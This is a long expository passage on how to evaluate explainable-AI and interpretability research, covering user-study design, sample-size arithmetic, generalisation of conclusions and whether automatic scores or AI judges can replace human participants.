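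In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) concluded from the two studies that existing explanation methods are not useful for decision-making. Two tasks and a handful of methods are too few to support such a general conclusion. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model in the fraud study may have been using the same signals as the analysts, which would have left the explanations little to add.

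Their advice on method is easier to accept. They recommend working with experts to define a concrete use, then comparing candidate methods, including some that are not explanations. Because studies with professionals are slow and expensive, they suggest narrowing the candidates with cheaper tests first, as long as the final study involves real users.

### Does a paper have to show that someone can use it?

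Orgad and colleagues argued in 2026 that the field should judge interpretability research by the actions it makes possible, as well as by how well it explains models. They define an action as a decision that people would not have made without the findings and that serves a goal outside interpretability, such as a safer model or a better diagnosis. This definition requires researchers to compare what people decided with what they would have decided without the findings.

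Their checklist has six steps. In the case of a paper that claims to have found the cause of false medical advice in a language model, the authors would:

1. Define a goal, such as reducing the number of false statements about drug doses.
2. Identify the audience, here the engineers who maintain the model.
3. Propose a concrete action, such as changing a particular component.
4. Carry out the action and measure its effect.
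5. Test it in realistic conditions, with a large model and real questions from patients.
6. Check that it works better than standard methods, carries over to other settings, leaves the model's other abilities intact, and gives explanations that the audience can use.

The comparison with standard methods is probably the most demanding part. Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers often compare interpretability methods only with one another. They cite AxBench, a set of tests on which simply instructing a language model or training it further often controlled its behaviour better than interpretability methods did. An interpretability method can therefore outperform all the others and still give engineers no reason to use it.

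Some researchers object that science often becomes useful in ways nobody could have planned. In *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), David Bau, who studies the insides of neural networks, uses the history of Venetian glassmaking to argue for research driven by curiosity. As Orgad and colleagues summarise the argument, we don't yet know which techniques will lead to useful findings. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post that favours research with measurable goals, asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their work would change the world.

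The two sides are closer than this suggests. Orgad and colleagues also defend exploratory work, and the post recommends some of it, provided that researchers later check their findings on a measurable task. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains that such a check is needed because researchers easily fool themselves, and an objective task helps them find out whether their insights are true. Nanda adds that a true insight may still be useless.

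Understanding can be enough if that is all a paper claims, but the authors still have to test it. Researchers who say they have worked out how a model adds numbers don't need to improve its arithmetic, but they could predict which sums it will get wrong and then check. If they also write that their findings will help engineers repair the model, they need to show engineers repairing it with those findings, or present this as a hope.

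Evidence that explanations are useful also cannot replace evidence that people understand the model. The highlights that helped people match articles did not explain the model, and the random heatmaps may have helped people spot fake hotel reviews. If officers in the loan study made better decisions with the explanations, the paper could report, with invented figures: "Officers who saw the explanations made the right decision on 78% of applications, compared with 75% both for those who saw only the recommendations and for those who saw placebo explanations. We have not tested whether officers can predict the model's recommendations."

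## Who should take part, how many, and how far do the results reach?

Participants should resemble the intended users in every way that could affect the result, and there should be enough of them to detect the smallest difference that matters. The conclusions then apply to similar people doing a similar task. A broader claim needs a supporting argument or another study.

Many published studies fall short of this. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 papers on explainable AI that included a user study. They report that most of the studies lacked essentials such as reproducible methods, a discussion of limitations, a baseline or placebo explanations, and that most tested people and settings that had little in common with the real ones. So a paper can include a user study and still offer weak evidence for its claim.

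### Who can stand in for the intended users?

Lay participants can stand in for professionals if the task doesn't require professional knowledge. If a paper claims that people can follow a list of five if-then rules, almost any adult who reads the language will do. If it claims that radiologists can tell from a heatmap when a model has mistaken a scar for a tumour, lay participants are unsuitable because they don't know what either looks like on a scan.

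Results from lay people can even mislead about whether an explanation helps or harms experts. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites an experiment by Paleja and colleagues in which explanations improved novices' performance but worsened experts'.

Students are convenient participants, but they often know too much about computers. In the survey's example, an interface explains loan decisions to bank customers. Researchers shouldn't test it only on computer science students, who may already know how such explanations work.

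A study's results can depend heavily on whether its participants have experience with AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI system's suggestion, in some cases with a text explaining it, and then made a final choice. When their first choice was right and the AI was wrong, participants who read the explanation switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time if they had no experience with AI, and 36.9% of the time if they did. These percentages come from small subgroups, but a study that recruited only computer science students could have missed much of the harm.

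Researchers can ask about participants' technical background in a question or two, but many don't. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies from 2012 to 2022. In 152 of them, researchers presented their participants as lay users, but in 107 of those (70.4%), Peters and Carman found no sign that anyone had checked for a technical background.

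The authors' collaborators are the most doubtful substitutes, even when they belong to the right profession. A doctor who helped design a system has had months to learn its quirks and knows what result the team hopes for. Collaborators can help find bugs and unclear instructions before the main study. They can also be the right participants if the claim is about them, for example that a debugging tool helped the team's own engineers find four faults. But testing a claim about hospital doctors requires doctors who had no part in the project.

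A study can recruit the right participants and still give them the wrong task. People who can predict a model's output don't necessarily make better decisions with the model, so having 40 radiologists guess its output doesn't show how they would use its explanations in a clinic.

### Choosing a sample size

Suppose researchers want to know whether explanations help people predict a model. They will randomly assign participants to see explanations or not, and score each person by the percentage of correct predictions. To choose the number of participants, they need to settle four things:

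1. The smallest difference between the groups that would matter in practice, say 10 percentage points.
2. How much individual scores vary. A pilot or a similar earlier study might suggest a standard deviation of 15 points, which roughly means that a typical person scores 15 points above or below the average.
3. The acceptable risk of a false alarm. The convention is 5%, so if explanations made no difference, one study in 20 would still report an effect.
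4. The power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The convention is 80%.

The number of people needed in each group is then about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a 10-point difference this gives 2 × 7.84 × 2.25 = 35.3, so 36 people per group. For a 5-point difference it gives about 142, because halving the difference quadruples the sample. A 2-point difference would take nearly 900 people per group.

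Researchers should base the smallest gain their study is designed to detect on what would matter to users, not on what they hope to find. Haag (2026) combined the results of 27 articles in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* and found that, on average, explanations added little to what people achieved with the AI's advice alone. A study that can detect only gains of 10 points or more in decision accuracy may therefore be too small to detect the gains that explanations usually bring.

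Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With ten people per group and the same standard deviation, a difference has to reach about 14 points to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 5 points, the study will usually miss it, and any significant benefit it does report will be at least nearly three times the true difference.

Copying the sample size of earlier papers is risky. According to the survey, experiments with separate groups recruited about 350 lay people on average, but the right number depends on the design. In the example above, 350 people split into two groups would be enough to detect a 5-point difference, but split into seven groups, they would be enough to detect only differences of about 8 points between any two groups.

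Researchers can use fewer participants if everyone tries both conditions, since each person then serves as their own comparison. If participants' scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, about 20 people in total can be enough to detect the 10-point difference, instead of 72. But participants can't forget what an explanation has taught them about the model, so this design suits tasks in which little carries over from one condition to the next. Researchers also have to randomize the order of the conditions for each participant, or they may mistake the effect of practice for an effect of the explanations.

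Sometimes the number of available people limits the sample size. If only 12 surgeons in a country perform an operation, nine of them make a good sample. Peters and Carman consider practical limits like this a legitimate reason for a sample size, as long as the authors state it. They also point out that a sample can be too big, because a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a huge study. Authors should therefore report the size of the difference and its margin of error as well as whether it was significant.

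### Why 20 answers from one person are not 20 observations

If each of the 36 people in a group answers 20 questions, the group gives 720 answers. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so researchers should not analyse them as 720 separate observations. Somebody who has misunderstood the instructions may get nearly all 20 wrong, and asking that person another 20 questions would reveal little about anyone else.

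The number of truly independent answers that would be equally informative is

m × k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of people, k is the number of answers from each, and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. If people are right 70% of the time on average and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, ρ is only about 0.06. Even so, the 720 answers are worth about 336 independent ones.

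That is enough to change a paper's conclusion. If the two groups differ by 5 points, an analysis that treats every answer as independent gives p ≈ 0.04, which would count as a significant effect. The correct analysis gives p ≈ 0.16.

Asking each person more questions makes their score more precise, but it can only partly reduce the number of people needed. With 80 questions each instead of 20, the researchers would need about 24 people per group to detect a 10-point difference. They would still need at least about 20 per group no matter how many questions they asked, because the remaining variation comes from real differences between people.

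The simplest correct analysis gives each participant one score and compares the scores. Another option is a mixed-effects model, which accounts for some people being better than others and some questions being harder. Spillner and colleagues used such models to study how long people spent on explanations and what made them change their minds. For some other tests, though, they treated 3,544 decisions by fewer than 300 people as independent. In one of these tests, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after people saw the AI's suggestions. That result was clear enough that it would probably survive a correction, but a borderline one might not.

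The problem is greatest when a few participants each make many decisions. In the fraud study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, three analysts reviewed 3,500 orders between them, which gives a detailed picture of how those three responded to explanations. But if one of them habitually ignored the explanations, a third of the data would reflect that habit, and having the same three analysts review more orders would not show how common it is among fraud analysts.

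### When a few interviews are the right choice

A small interview study is the right choice when researchers don't yet know what could go wrong. Before testing whether a heatmap helps radiologists, they might ask ten radiologists to think aloud while using it. They could learn that some radiologists take red to mean "dangerous" when it means "important to the model", a mistake the researchers might not have thought to ask about in a questionnaire.

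Ten people are enough to reveal common problems. If 30% of radiologists would misread the colours, the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. For a problem that affects 5% of them, the chance is only 40%. If none of the ten misreads the colours, up to about a quarter of all radiologists still might. The study therefore supports the claim that some radiologists misread the colours, but gives only a very rough idea of how many.

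The formula for detecting differences between groups doesn't apply to interviews. A common rule is to continue until saturation, the point at which new interviews stop producing new ideas. Authors still have to say which rule they used, but none of the 27 purely interview-based or similar studies that Peters and Carman reviewed gave a reason for its sample size.

Interviews are also rare in some parts of the field. Of the 68 heatmap studies Müller reviewed, only two were interview studies and nearly all the rest were experiments. Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend using the whole range of methods, from interviews to controlled experiments, and working with researchers who specialise in studying people.

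### How far do the conclusions reach?

For each of the 220 studies, Peters and Carman compared the conclusions with the people tested. They found no justification for the sample size in 194 studies (88.2%), though they would have accepted almost any reason, including a lack of money or consistency with earlier work. Pilot studies may not need a justification, but only 11 of the 220 were described by their authors as preliminary or exploratory.

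In 150 papers (68.2%), the conclusions went beyond the people studied, for example by stating what "users" or "people" prefer without qualification. The scoring was strict, because one such sentence was enough even if the authors stated their limits elsewhere. Peters and Carman reply that authors revise their papers many times and could have corrected the sentence. Still, some authors may just have been following the usual style, so the 68.2% is best read as the share of papers that could give a reader too broad an idea of the results.

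Broad conclusions would be less worrying if they came from larger studies. Among the 126 purely quantitative studies, those with broad conclusions didn't have significantly larger samples than the rest (p = 0.061), but the difference was significant when Peters and Carman left out papers that hadn't been peer reviewed (p = 0.027). The correlation was weak in both analyses (0.17 and 0.21), so it remains unclear whether there is a link. Even a large sample wouldn't justify a broad conclusion if it contained the wrong people, such as computer science students in a study meant to apply to bank customers.

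Peters and Carman show how to reword an overbroad conclusion. One paper on recommendations stated:

> "People prefer item-centric but not user-centric or socio-centric explanations."

Their version is:

> "Participants preferred item-centric but not user-centric or socio-centric explanations."

With the new subject and the past tense, the sentence reports what happened in the study instead of making a claim about all people. This is accurate, but readers also want to know whether they should expect the same from their own users. Peters and Carman therefore recommend that authors also state whom the result should apply to and why. This paper could have said that similar preferences could be expected among adults who often use recommendation sites, because the participants were such people, and that the study provided no evidence about anyone else.

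### Preregistration and attention checks

Preregistration means publicly recording a study's hypotheses, measures, number of participants and rules for excluding people before collecting data. Without preregistration, readers can't tell how many analyses the researchers tried. If explanations have no effect and researchers test five independent outcomes at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A paper that reports only the significant outcome will look like good evidence that the explanations work.

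Researchers can still follow up surprises as long as they label the analysis as exploratory. Spillner and colleagues did this when an attention check gave an unexpected result. Online studies often include such checks to catch people who click through without reading, and theirs had two. One was an ordinary question in the final questionnaire that told people which answer to pick, and 8.7% failed it. The other was hidden inside an explanation and told people to choose the wrong option. Of those who passed the ordinary check, 87% failed the hidden one.

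Participants did about as well as people in an earlier laboratory study, and those who decided quickly were no less accurate than those who took their time. This counted against the researchers' initial assumption that almost nobody had taken the task seriously. The hidden check was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read the explanation. In general, they spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them.

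If the team had excluded everyone who failed, only the 13% who read explanations unusually carefully would have remained, and readers would have learned very little about ordinary users. An attention check should test whether participants are following the instructions. Whether they read the explanation is part of what researchers are studying, so researchers should measure it and keep participants who don't read it in the analysis.

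### Sharing materials, ethics approval and null results

Other researchers can check a study only if they can see what the participants saw. After reading hundreds of experiments on how people use AI, Jason Collins reported little preregistration, samples too small for their purpose, and open data in fewer than 10% of the papers (*Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, 2025). When Collins emailed authors to ask for data and materials, about 20% sent them within a day, typically academics in economics, management and business schools. Most of the others never replied.

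Two leading conferences, CHI and NeurIPS, encouraged authors to share such materials but didn't require it. Collins compares the situation to psychology before its replication crisis, in which a large project reproduced only 36% of published findings. Collins doesn't expect a similar reckoning, because rebuilding a custom model and interface takes too many resources for most people to try.

This is one reader's experience, and Collins didn't choose the papers systematically or count their faults. The experiments also covered the use of AI in general, not only explanations. But Collins's complaints about small samples and missing materials match the findings of more systematic reviews by Peters and Carman and by Pičulin and colleagues. Collins advises readers to change their minds only slightly after a single striking result, and to wait for independent, preregistered replications. That seems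 sensible for any study whose materials are unavailable.

Researchers who run a study of explanations should share the test cases, the model's outputs, every explanation as it appeared on screen, the instructions, the anonymised answers and the analysis code. In the paper, they should state how they recruited and paid people, how many were in each group, how many they excluded and why, and which statistical test they used. *Evaluation of explainable AI by medical experts*, a survey of studies with medical practitioners, found that reports often omitted basic details such as the interface, the location and the payment. Few of the studies tested for statistical significance, and the survey links this omission to overly optimistic conclusions.

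Authors should also say whether an ethics board approved the study and how participants gave consent, even for a simple questionnaire. Moshkovitz and colleagues, for instance, give the approval number for their survey of practitioners. Approval means that a board has considered the risks to participants, but it isn't evidence that the sample is large enough or the conclusions are sound.

Papers should also report null results, like the many that Müller found for heatmaps, because anyone choosing a method needs to know about them. If researchers publish only their successes, the average published effect will be too high. Haag found that studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. This is a good reason to trust the more careful studies, though it doesn't prove that the bias caused the gains.

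A null result also needs a margin of error. Suppose the groups of 36 differ by only 1 point. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about −6 to 8 points, so explanations might still help by 5 points or do some harm. This result makes a benefit of 10 points unlikely, but it doesn't show that explanations have no effect.

### Can a machine-learning paper afford this?

Many researchers object that user studies are too slow and expensive for papers about new methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that cost and delay may explain why so few machine-learning papers include one. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* notes that, for the same reasons, researchers usually run user studies only when a system is nearly finished.

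The objection is strongest for studies with professionals. Most teams can't run a trial with 142 cancer specialists in each group, and running one for every new method would be wasteful. Studies with lay people are much cheaper. At $12 an hour, paying 72 people for 20 minutes each would cost $288, plus the recruitment site's fees. Experiments with a few hundred people are also feasible. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, recruited 200 people to test four levels of explanation correctness. Designing and checking the study will usually cost more than paying the participants.

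A modest study can support a useful claim if the authors choose the claim to fit. The figures below again assume a standard deviation of 15 points:

| Study | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with 10 radiologists | Some radiologists misread the display in these ways | How common each problem is |
| 20 radiologists predict the model's output on new scans | Their average accuracy, to within about 7 points | Whether the explanations are the reason for it |
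| 72 lay people in two groups | Whether explanations raise accuracy by about 10 points on a simplified task | Smaller effects, and effects on radiologists |
| 284 lay people in two groups | Whether they raise it by about 5 points | Effects on radiologists |

The option in the second row is probably the most neglected. If 20 radiologists from several hospitals predict the model correctly 78% of the time on average, the authors can say that radiologists like these do so about 71% to 85% of the time on scans like these. Recruiting 20 radiologists takes effort, but far less than running a clinical trial.

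Some teams can't afford even this, or their method is at too early a stage to test with people. They can still publish it with a functional evaluation, as long as they don't claim that radiologists understand it.

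## Can automatic scores or AI judges replace human participants?

Automatic scores and AI judges can replace human participants only on tasks where somebody has shown that they predict how well people do. On other tasks, they can help researchers choose which explanations to test, but they don't show that people understand those explanations.

The case for automatic scoring is mainly practical. Researchers can score thousands of explanations in the same way, and other teams can repeat the procedure. One early team scored all 4,096 features of a sparse autoencoder. A person answering ten questions about each feature, at half a minute per question, would have needed about 340 hours, and the results would have shown only how well that one person understood the features.

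Authors who offer such a score as evidence of interpretability assume that a better score means better human understanding. For faithfulness scores, such as those from deletion tests, they assume both that the score measures faithfulness and that people better understand explanations that are more faithful.

### Do people learn more from more faithful explanations?

Baer and colleagues tested the second assumption in a preregistered experiment. Their 200 participants looked at wavy lines and predicted whether an AI would put each one in class A or B. Every line was random except for one short stretch, which contained a peak in class A and a valley in class B. Similar peaks and valleys occurred by chance elsewhere, so participants needed a heatmap to find the stretch that mattered. The heatmap highlighted that stretch without indicating the class.

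The "AI" was a rule the researchers wrote, so they knew the correct explanation and could make the heatmap wrong by an exact amount. One group saw a heatmap that covered the right stretch completely. The other three groups saw it shifted sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each prediction, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Afterwards they described the rule they thought the AI used.

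| Heatmap in the right place | Correct predictions (50% by chance) | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People with the 70% and 55% heatmaps did clearly worse than people with correct ones. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, probably because people at 70% were already close to guessing. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, partly because scores in the 100% group varied more than expected. The 95% confidence interval ran from 14.8 points worse to 1.7 points better. If the true difference is about the observed 6.6 points, a new study would need roughly 160 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

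Even correct heatmaps helped only some people. In the 100% group, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of their predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. A high prediction score also didn't guarantee that a person could explain what the AI was doing. Of those 23 participants, only 12 named the right rule, nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. The other 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without working out the rule, or they may have struggled to put it into words.

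This is good evidence that large errors in an explanation can harm understanding. It is less useful for judging the small improvements that papers on new methods usually report. Baer and colleagues measured correctness as overlap with a known region, and nobody knows where real explanation methods would fall on that scale. They also tested only one kind of error. Because they had no group without heatmaps, we can't tell whether the 70% heatmaps were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place.

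### Why an earlier study found no clear link

Colin, Fel and colleagues had looked for the same link in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), using real models and real attribution methods. Their 1,150 participants learned to predict an image classifier's output from examples with heatmaps, then predicted its output on new images without heatmaps. In the three tasks, the classifier had to distinguish huskies from wolves, where it relied on the background; two families of leaves; and kit foxes from red foxes, which it often confused.

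A method's usefulness depended on the task. After the last training session on huskies and wolves, people who had seen GradCAM heatmaps predicted the classifier's output correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen none. The plain gradient was among the least useful methods on that task but among the most useful for leaves, and no method helped with the foxes.

Deletion scores did not predict how useful the methods were to people. If anything, methods with better scores were slightly less useful. Colin and colleagues found that usefulness was more strongly related to how similar the highlighted areas looked in the two classes. A heatmap can show that a classifier relies on a fox's ears, but if both kinds of fox have similar ears, people still don't know what to look for.

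The two studies can both be right because they tested different things. Colin and colleagues compared six methods whose heatmaps differed in complexity and appearance as well as faithfulness, so another difference could have hidden the benefit of faithfulness. Their deletion scores may also have measured faithfulness poorly. Baer and colleagues changed only the heatmap's position, so they could attribute the drop in accuracy to errors in the heatmap. Their task also prevented people from relying on what they already knew about animals or plants.

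Faithfulness can therefore matter to people even though a standard faithfulness score fails to predict which method will help them.

### How a language model scores a feature

Researchers who study the insides of language models rely heavily on another kind of automatic score, in which AI models do the work of both the person who explains a feature and the person who reads the explanation. The usual procedure is:

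1. Run a large collection of text through the model and record which words activate the feature.
2. Show another language model, the explainer, some of the passages that activate it, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the description to a third model, the scorer, along with new passages.
4. Ask the scorer to predict where the feature is active, and compare its predictions with the recorded activations.

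The scorer's task varies by method. In simulation, it predicts how strongly each word activates the feature. In detection, it predicts only whether a passage activates the feature at all. In fuzzing, it checks whether the highlighted words fit the description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which a feature is described as words for American football positions, especially the tight end. The scorer should accept a passage in which "tight end" is highlighted and reject one in which "about" and "men" are highlighted.

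A low score can mean that the feature has no clear meaning or that the explainer described it badly. High scores can also be misleading. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that one team found its scores depended too much on whether a description covered all the activating passages, so broad descriptions scored well even when they were inaccurate. Heap and colleagues showed that features from a network with random parameters can score about as well as features from a trained one.

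The scores also depend on details that papers may not report. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored features from two language models in four ways, and varied the collection of text, the random choice of passages, the explainer and the wording of the description. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the sparse autoencoder, which many papers use the scores to compare. For simulation scores on the smaller model, the random choice of passages accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%.

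Average scores hid much of this instability. In the smaller model, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But for three of the four kinds of score, the ten best features from one random draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as little as they would by chance. A paper that displays its ten highest-scoring features may therefore be showing features that ranked highest by chance. van der Ben and colleagues tested only whether the scores were consistent, and a consistent score could fail to measure what people understand.

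### Scoring a feature without a description

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested features without using descriptions of them. They showed an evaluator five short passages, four that activated a feature and one that did not, and asked which was the odd one out. If a feature has a recognisable meaning, the evaluator should find the odd one out more often than the 20% expected by chance. People found it 65% of the time across 56 features.

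The AI model Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the same task, and its scores for the features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. The features tended to be slightly harder for the model than for people, so it probably wasn't relying on patterns that people couldn't see. Comparing people and AI on the same task gives better evidence than comparing them on different tasks. However, the people were the paper's authors, so the result may not apply to readers who have never studied such features.

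The result also doesn't hold for every AI model. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, found the intruder only 27% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the human scores. A method that used less compute, measuring how similar the passages were with a small network, had a correlation of only 0.48.

The intruder test avoids the problem of bad descriptions, but it measures only whether the passages have something recognisable in common, so even a feature from a random network could pass.

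Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, had a language model predict the activity of image-model features from captions of parts of each image. On 14 images, its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with those of people who did the task by eye, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. The survey covered only two features, "branches" and "water", and the AI scored higher than the average person on both. A paper that reported only the AI's score would have overstated how well people could use these descriptions. Across the image models they tested, they also found that standard measures of interpretability mostly failed to agree with this score or with one another in the expected way.

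### Judging an explanation is easier than standing in for its reader

AI judges seem to agree with people best when both apply a clear label to the same material. *RouterInterp* (2026), which studies how a language model routes text to its specialised parts, had two people and an AI scorer label the same examples. The people agreed with each other 81% of the time and with the AI 86% of the time. The study was small, and the people agreed with each other only moderately after correcting for chance, so matching them was not a very demanding test.

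Human and AI judges agree less on questions that need more judgement. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), their agreement was 0.75 on the quality of circuit descriptions but only 0.48 on whether a plan for checking an explanation was sound, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human opinions of explanations. GPT-5.4 rated explanations for qualities such as clarity, faithfulness and actionability, sometimes in the role of an end user with no technical background. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.693 with the average ratings of 48 people.

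That figure combines ratings of eight qualities across only four explanations. If people and the AI both gave every explanation high marks for clarity and low marks for revealing the model's inner workings, their ratings would correlate even if they disagreed about which explanation was best. For actionability, the correlation across the four explanations was −0.894, meaning the AI ranked them in nearly the opposite order from people, although four explanations are too few to draw conclusions about any single quality. Even perfect agreement would only show that the AI can predict people's opinions, which are poor evidence of understanding.

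The AI's faithfulness ratings also had almost no correlation with the results of a deletion-type test (−0.127). An AI judge that sees only an explanation and a short description of the model can't check the explanation against the model itself, so its rating can't replace a test on the model.

An AI judge can replace people in a study of understanding only if it benefits from explanations roughly as much as they do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave 28 people and two AI judges the same kind of counterfactual simulation task. The people and the AI judges saw a model's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether all birds fly, and predicted its answer to an altered question, such as whether some birds fly, first without the model's explanation and then with it.

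| | Gain in accuracy from explanations |
|---|---|
| People | 2 percentage points |
| Stronger AI judge | About 15 points |
| Weaker AI judge | About 31 points |

The human figure comes from a smaller set of questions, all about GPT-4, so the comparison is not exact. But the gap is large. On the questions people answered, the AI's predictions matched people's predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. People's confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, although their accuracy barely changed. A paper that used only the AI judges would have reported a substantial benefit and missed the overconfidence.

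### Can simulated participants at least rank explanations?

An AI might still identify the better explanation even if it gets the size of the benefit wrong. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested this by having 14 AI models take part in adapted versions of five published human studies. The correlation between the AI and human rankings of the explanations averaged 0.65, where 1 means the rankings were identical and −1 means they were reversed. Averages for individual models ranged from 0.31 to 0.88.

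Their argument for trusting rankings starts from the AI's error for each explanation, which is its average result minus the human average. If h is the human average and e is the AI's error, the AI is certain to put explanations A and B in the right order when

|e_A − e_B| < |h_A − h_B|.

Suppose people score 70% with A and 60% with B, while the AI scores 90% and 83%. The AI's scores are 20 and 23 points too high, but A still comes first because these errors differ by only 3 points, less than the 10-point gap between people's scores. If people had scored 62% and 60%, the same errors would have given the AI 82% and 83%, and B would have come first.

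Simulated participants are thus most reliable when explanations differ greatly in how much they help people. Their rankings are much less reliable when researchers compare a new method with a slightly older one, as they often want to do. Researchers also can't tell how large the differences are without human results, although a pilot study could give a rough estimate.

The average of 0.65 is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the five studies ranked only three conditions, and with three conditions, half of all random rankings score 0.5 or higher. Scores also varied between studies for the same AI. Claude 4.8 Opus reproduced the human ranking perfectly in a teaching study but scored −0.5 in one where participants used explanations to improve a model. In a text-classification task, the AI models did so well without explanations that they had little room to improve with them. Kenny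 and colleagues present their method as a complement to user testing, not a replacement for it.

Collecting more AI responses doesn't solve these problems. With 100 responses, the models recovered about 93% of the comparisons in their own full-data rankings. This shows that 100 responses are usually enough to approximate a model's full-data ranking, but not that people would agree with it.

Research on other topics also suggests caution. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) found that GPT-4o did not accurately simulate the behaviour of 30 real participants. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that language models don't react as people do to small changes in wording that alter the meaning. Studies of explanations often depend on such changes.

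A more defensible use of AI participants is to narrow the choice of explanations. *ConSim* (2025), for instance, uses them to compare explanations on a scale that would be impractical with people, and treats the results as a reason to run human studies later.

### When an AI is the intended user

When an explanation is meant for an AI system, an AI participant is the intended user, so the objections to replacing people don't apply. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models for auditing games, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. If an AI investigator identifies the behaviour more often with an interpretability tool than without it, that is direct evidence that the tool helps this investigator find planted behaviours.

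*Agentic-imodels* (2026) develops predictive models for AI agents to read. It scores each one by testing how well language models can interpret it, and these scores correlated strongly with how well agents did on later tasks. Checking scores against later performance is a sensible way to validate them for AI readers.

Authors who make this kind of claim should name the AI system, its tools and its budget, and report how well it does without the explanations. They also need to retest when the system changes, because the same tool can affect two AI readers very differently, as Karvonen and colleagues found with Opus and Gemini.

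The claim that an AI auditor can use an explanation is separate from the claim that people can understand it, and both may matter in the same project. If an AI auditor reports its findings to a safety team, its success rate measures how well it finds problems, but only a test with people can show whether the team can tell a sound report from a mistaken one.

### Validating a score for one task

Suppose a bank wants to explain refused loans to its customers, and a team hopes that an AI judge can predict which explanations work. The human outcome is how often customers can say whether a given change to an application would reverse the refusal. The team could validate the judge as follows:

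1. Prepare about 20 versions of the explanations, including placebos, versions with known errors and several good versions that differ only slightly.
2. Fix the AI model, its instructions and the way it samples cases. Then score every version several times to see how much the scores vary.
3. Randomly assign customers to the versions and test them on new applications.
4. Check how often the judge prefers the version that helped customers more, reporting large and small human differences separately.
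5. Compare the judge with a trivial score, such as the length of the explanation.
6. Repeat the check on new versions that played no part in choosing the judge or its instructions.

The number of versions matters as much as the number of customers. To be statistically significant, a correlation has to reach about 0.95 with four versions, but only about 0.44 with 20. The cost can be modest when lay people are the right participants. Colin and colleagues estimated that evaluating one method on one task with 30 people costs about $50, so 20 versions would cost about $1,000. With 30 people per version and a standard deviation of 15 points, each average would still be uncertain by about 5 points either way, so the team would need more people to check the judge on small differences.

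The team might find that the judge picks the better version in 90% of pairs where the human results differ by at least 15 points, but in only 55% of closer pairs (invented figures). The team could then use the judge to discard weak explanations and test the remaining few with customers. It would have to repeat the validation before using the judge for loan officers, for a different kind of explanation or with a new AI model. It should also repeat the validation after using the judge's scores to revise the explanations, because the revisions may raise the scores without helping customers.
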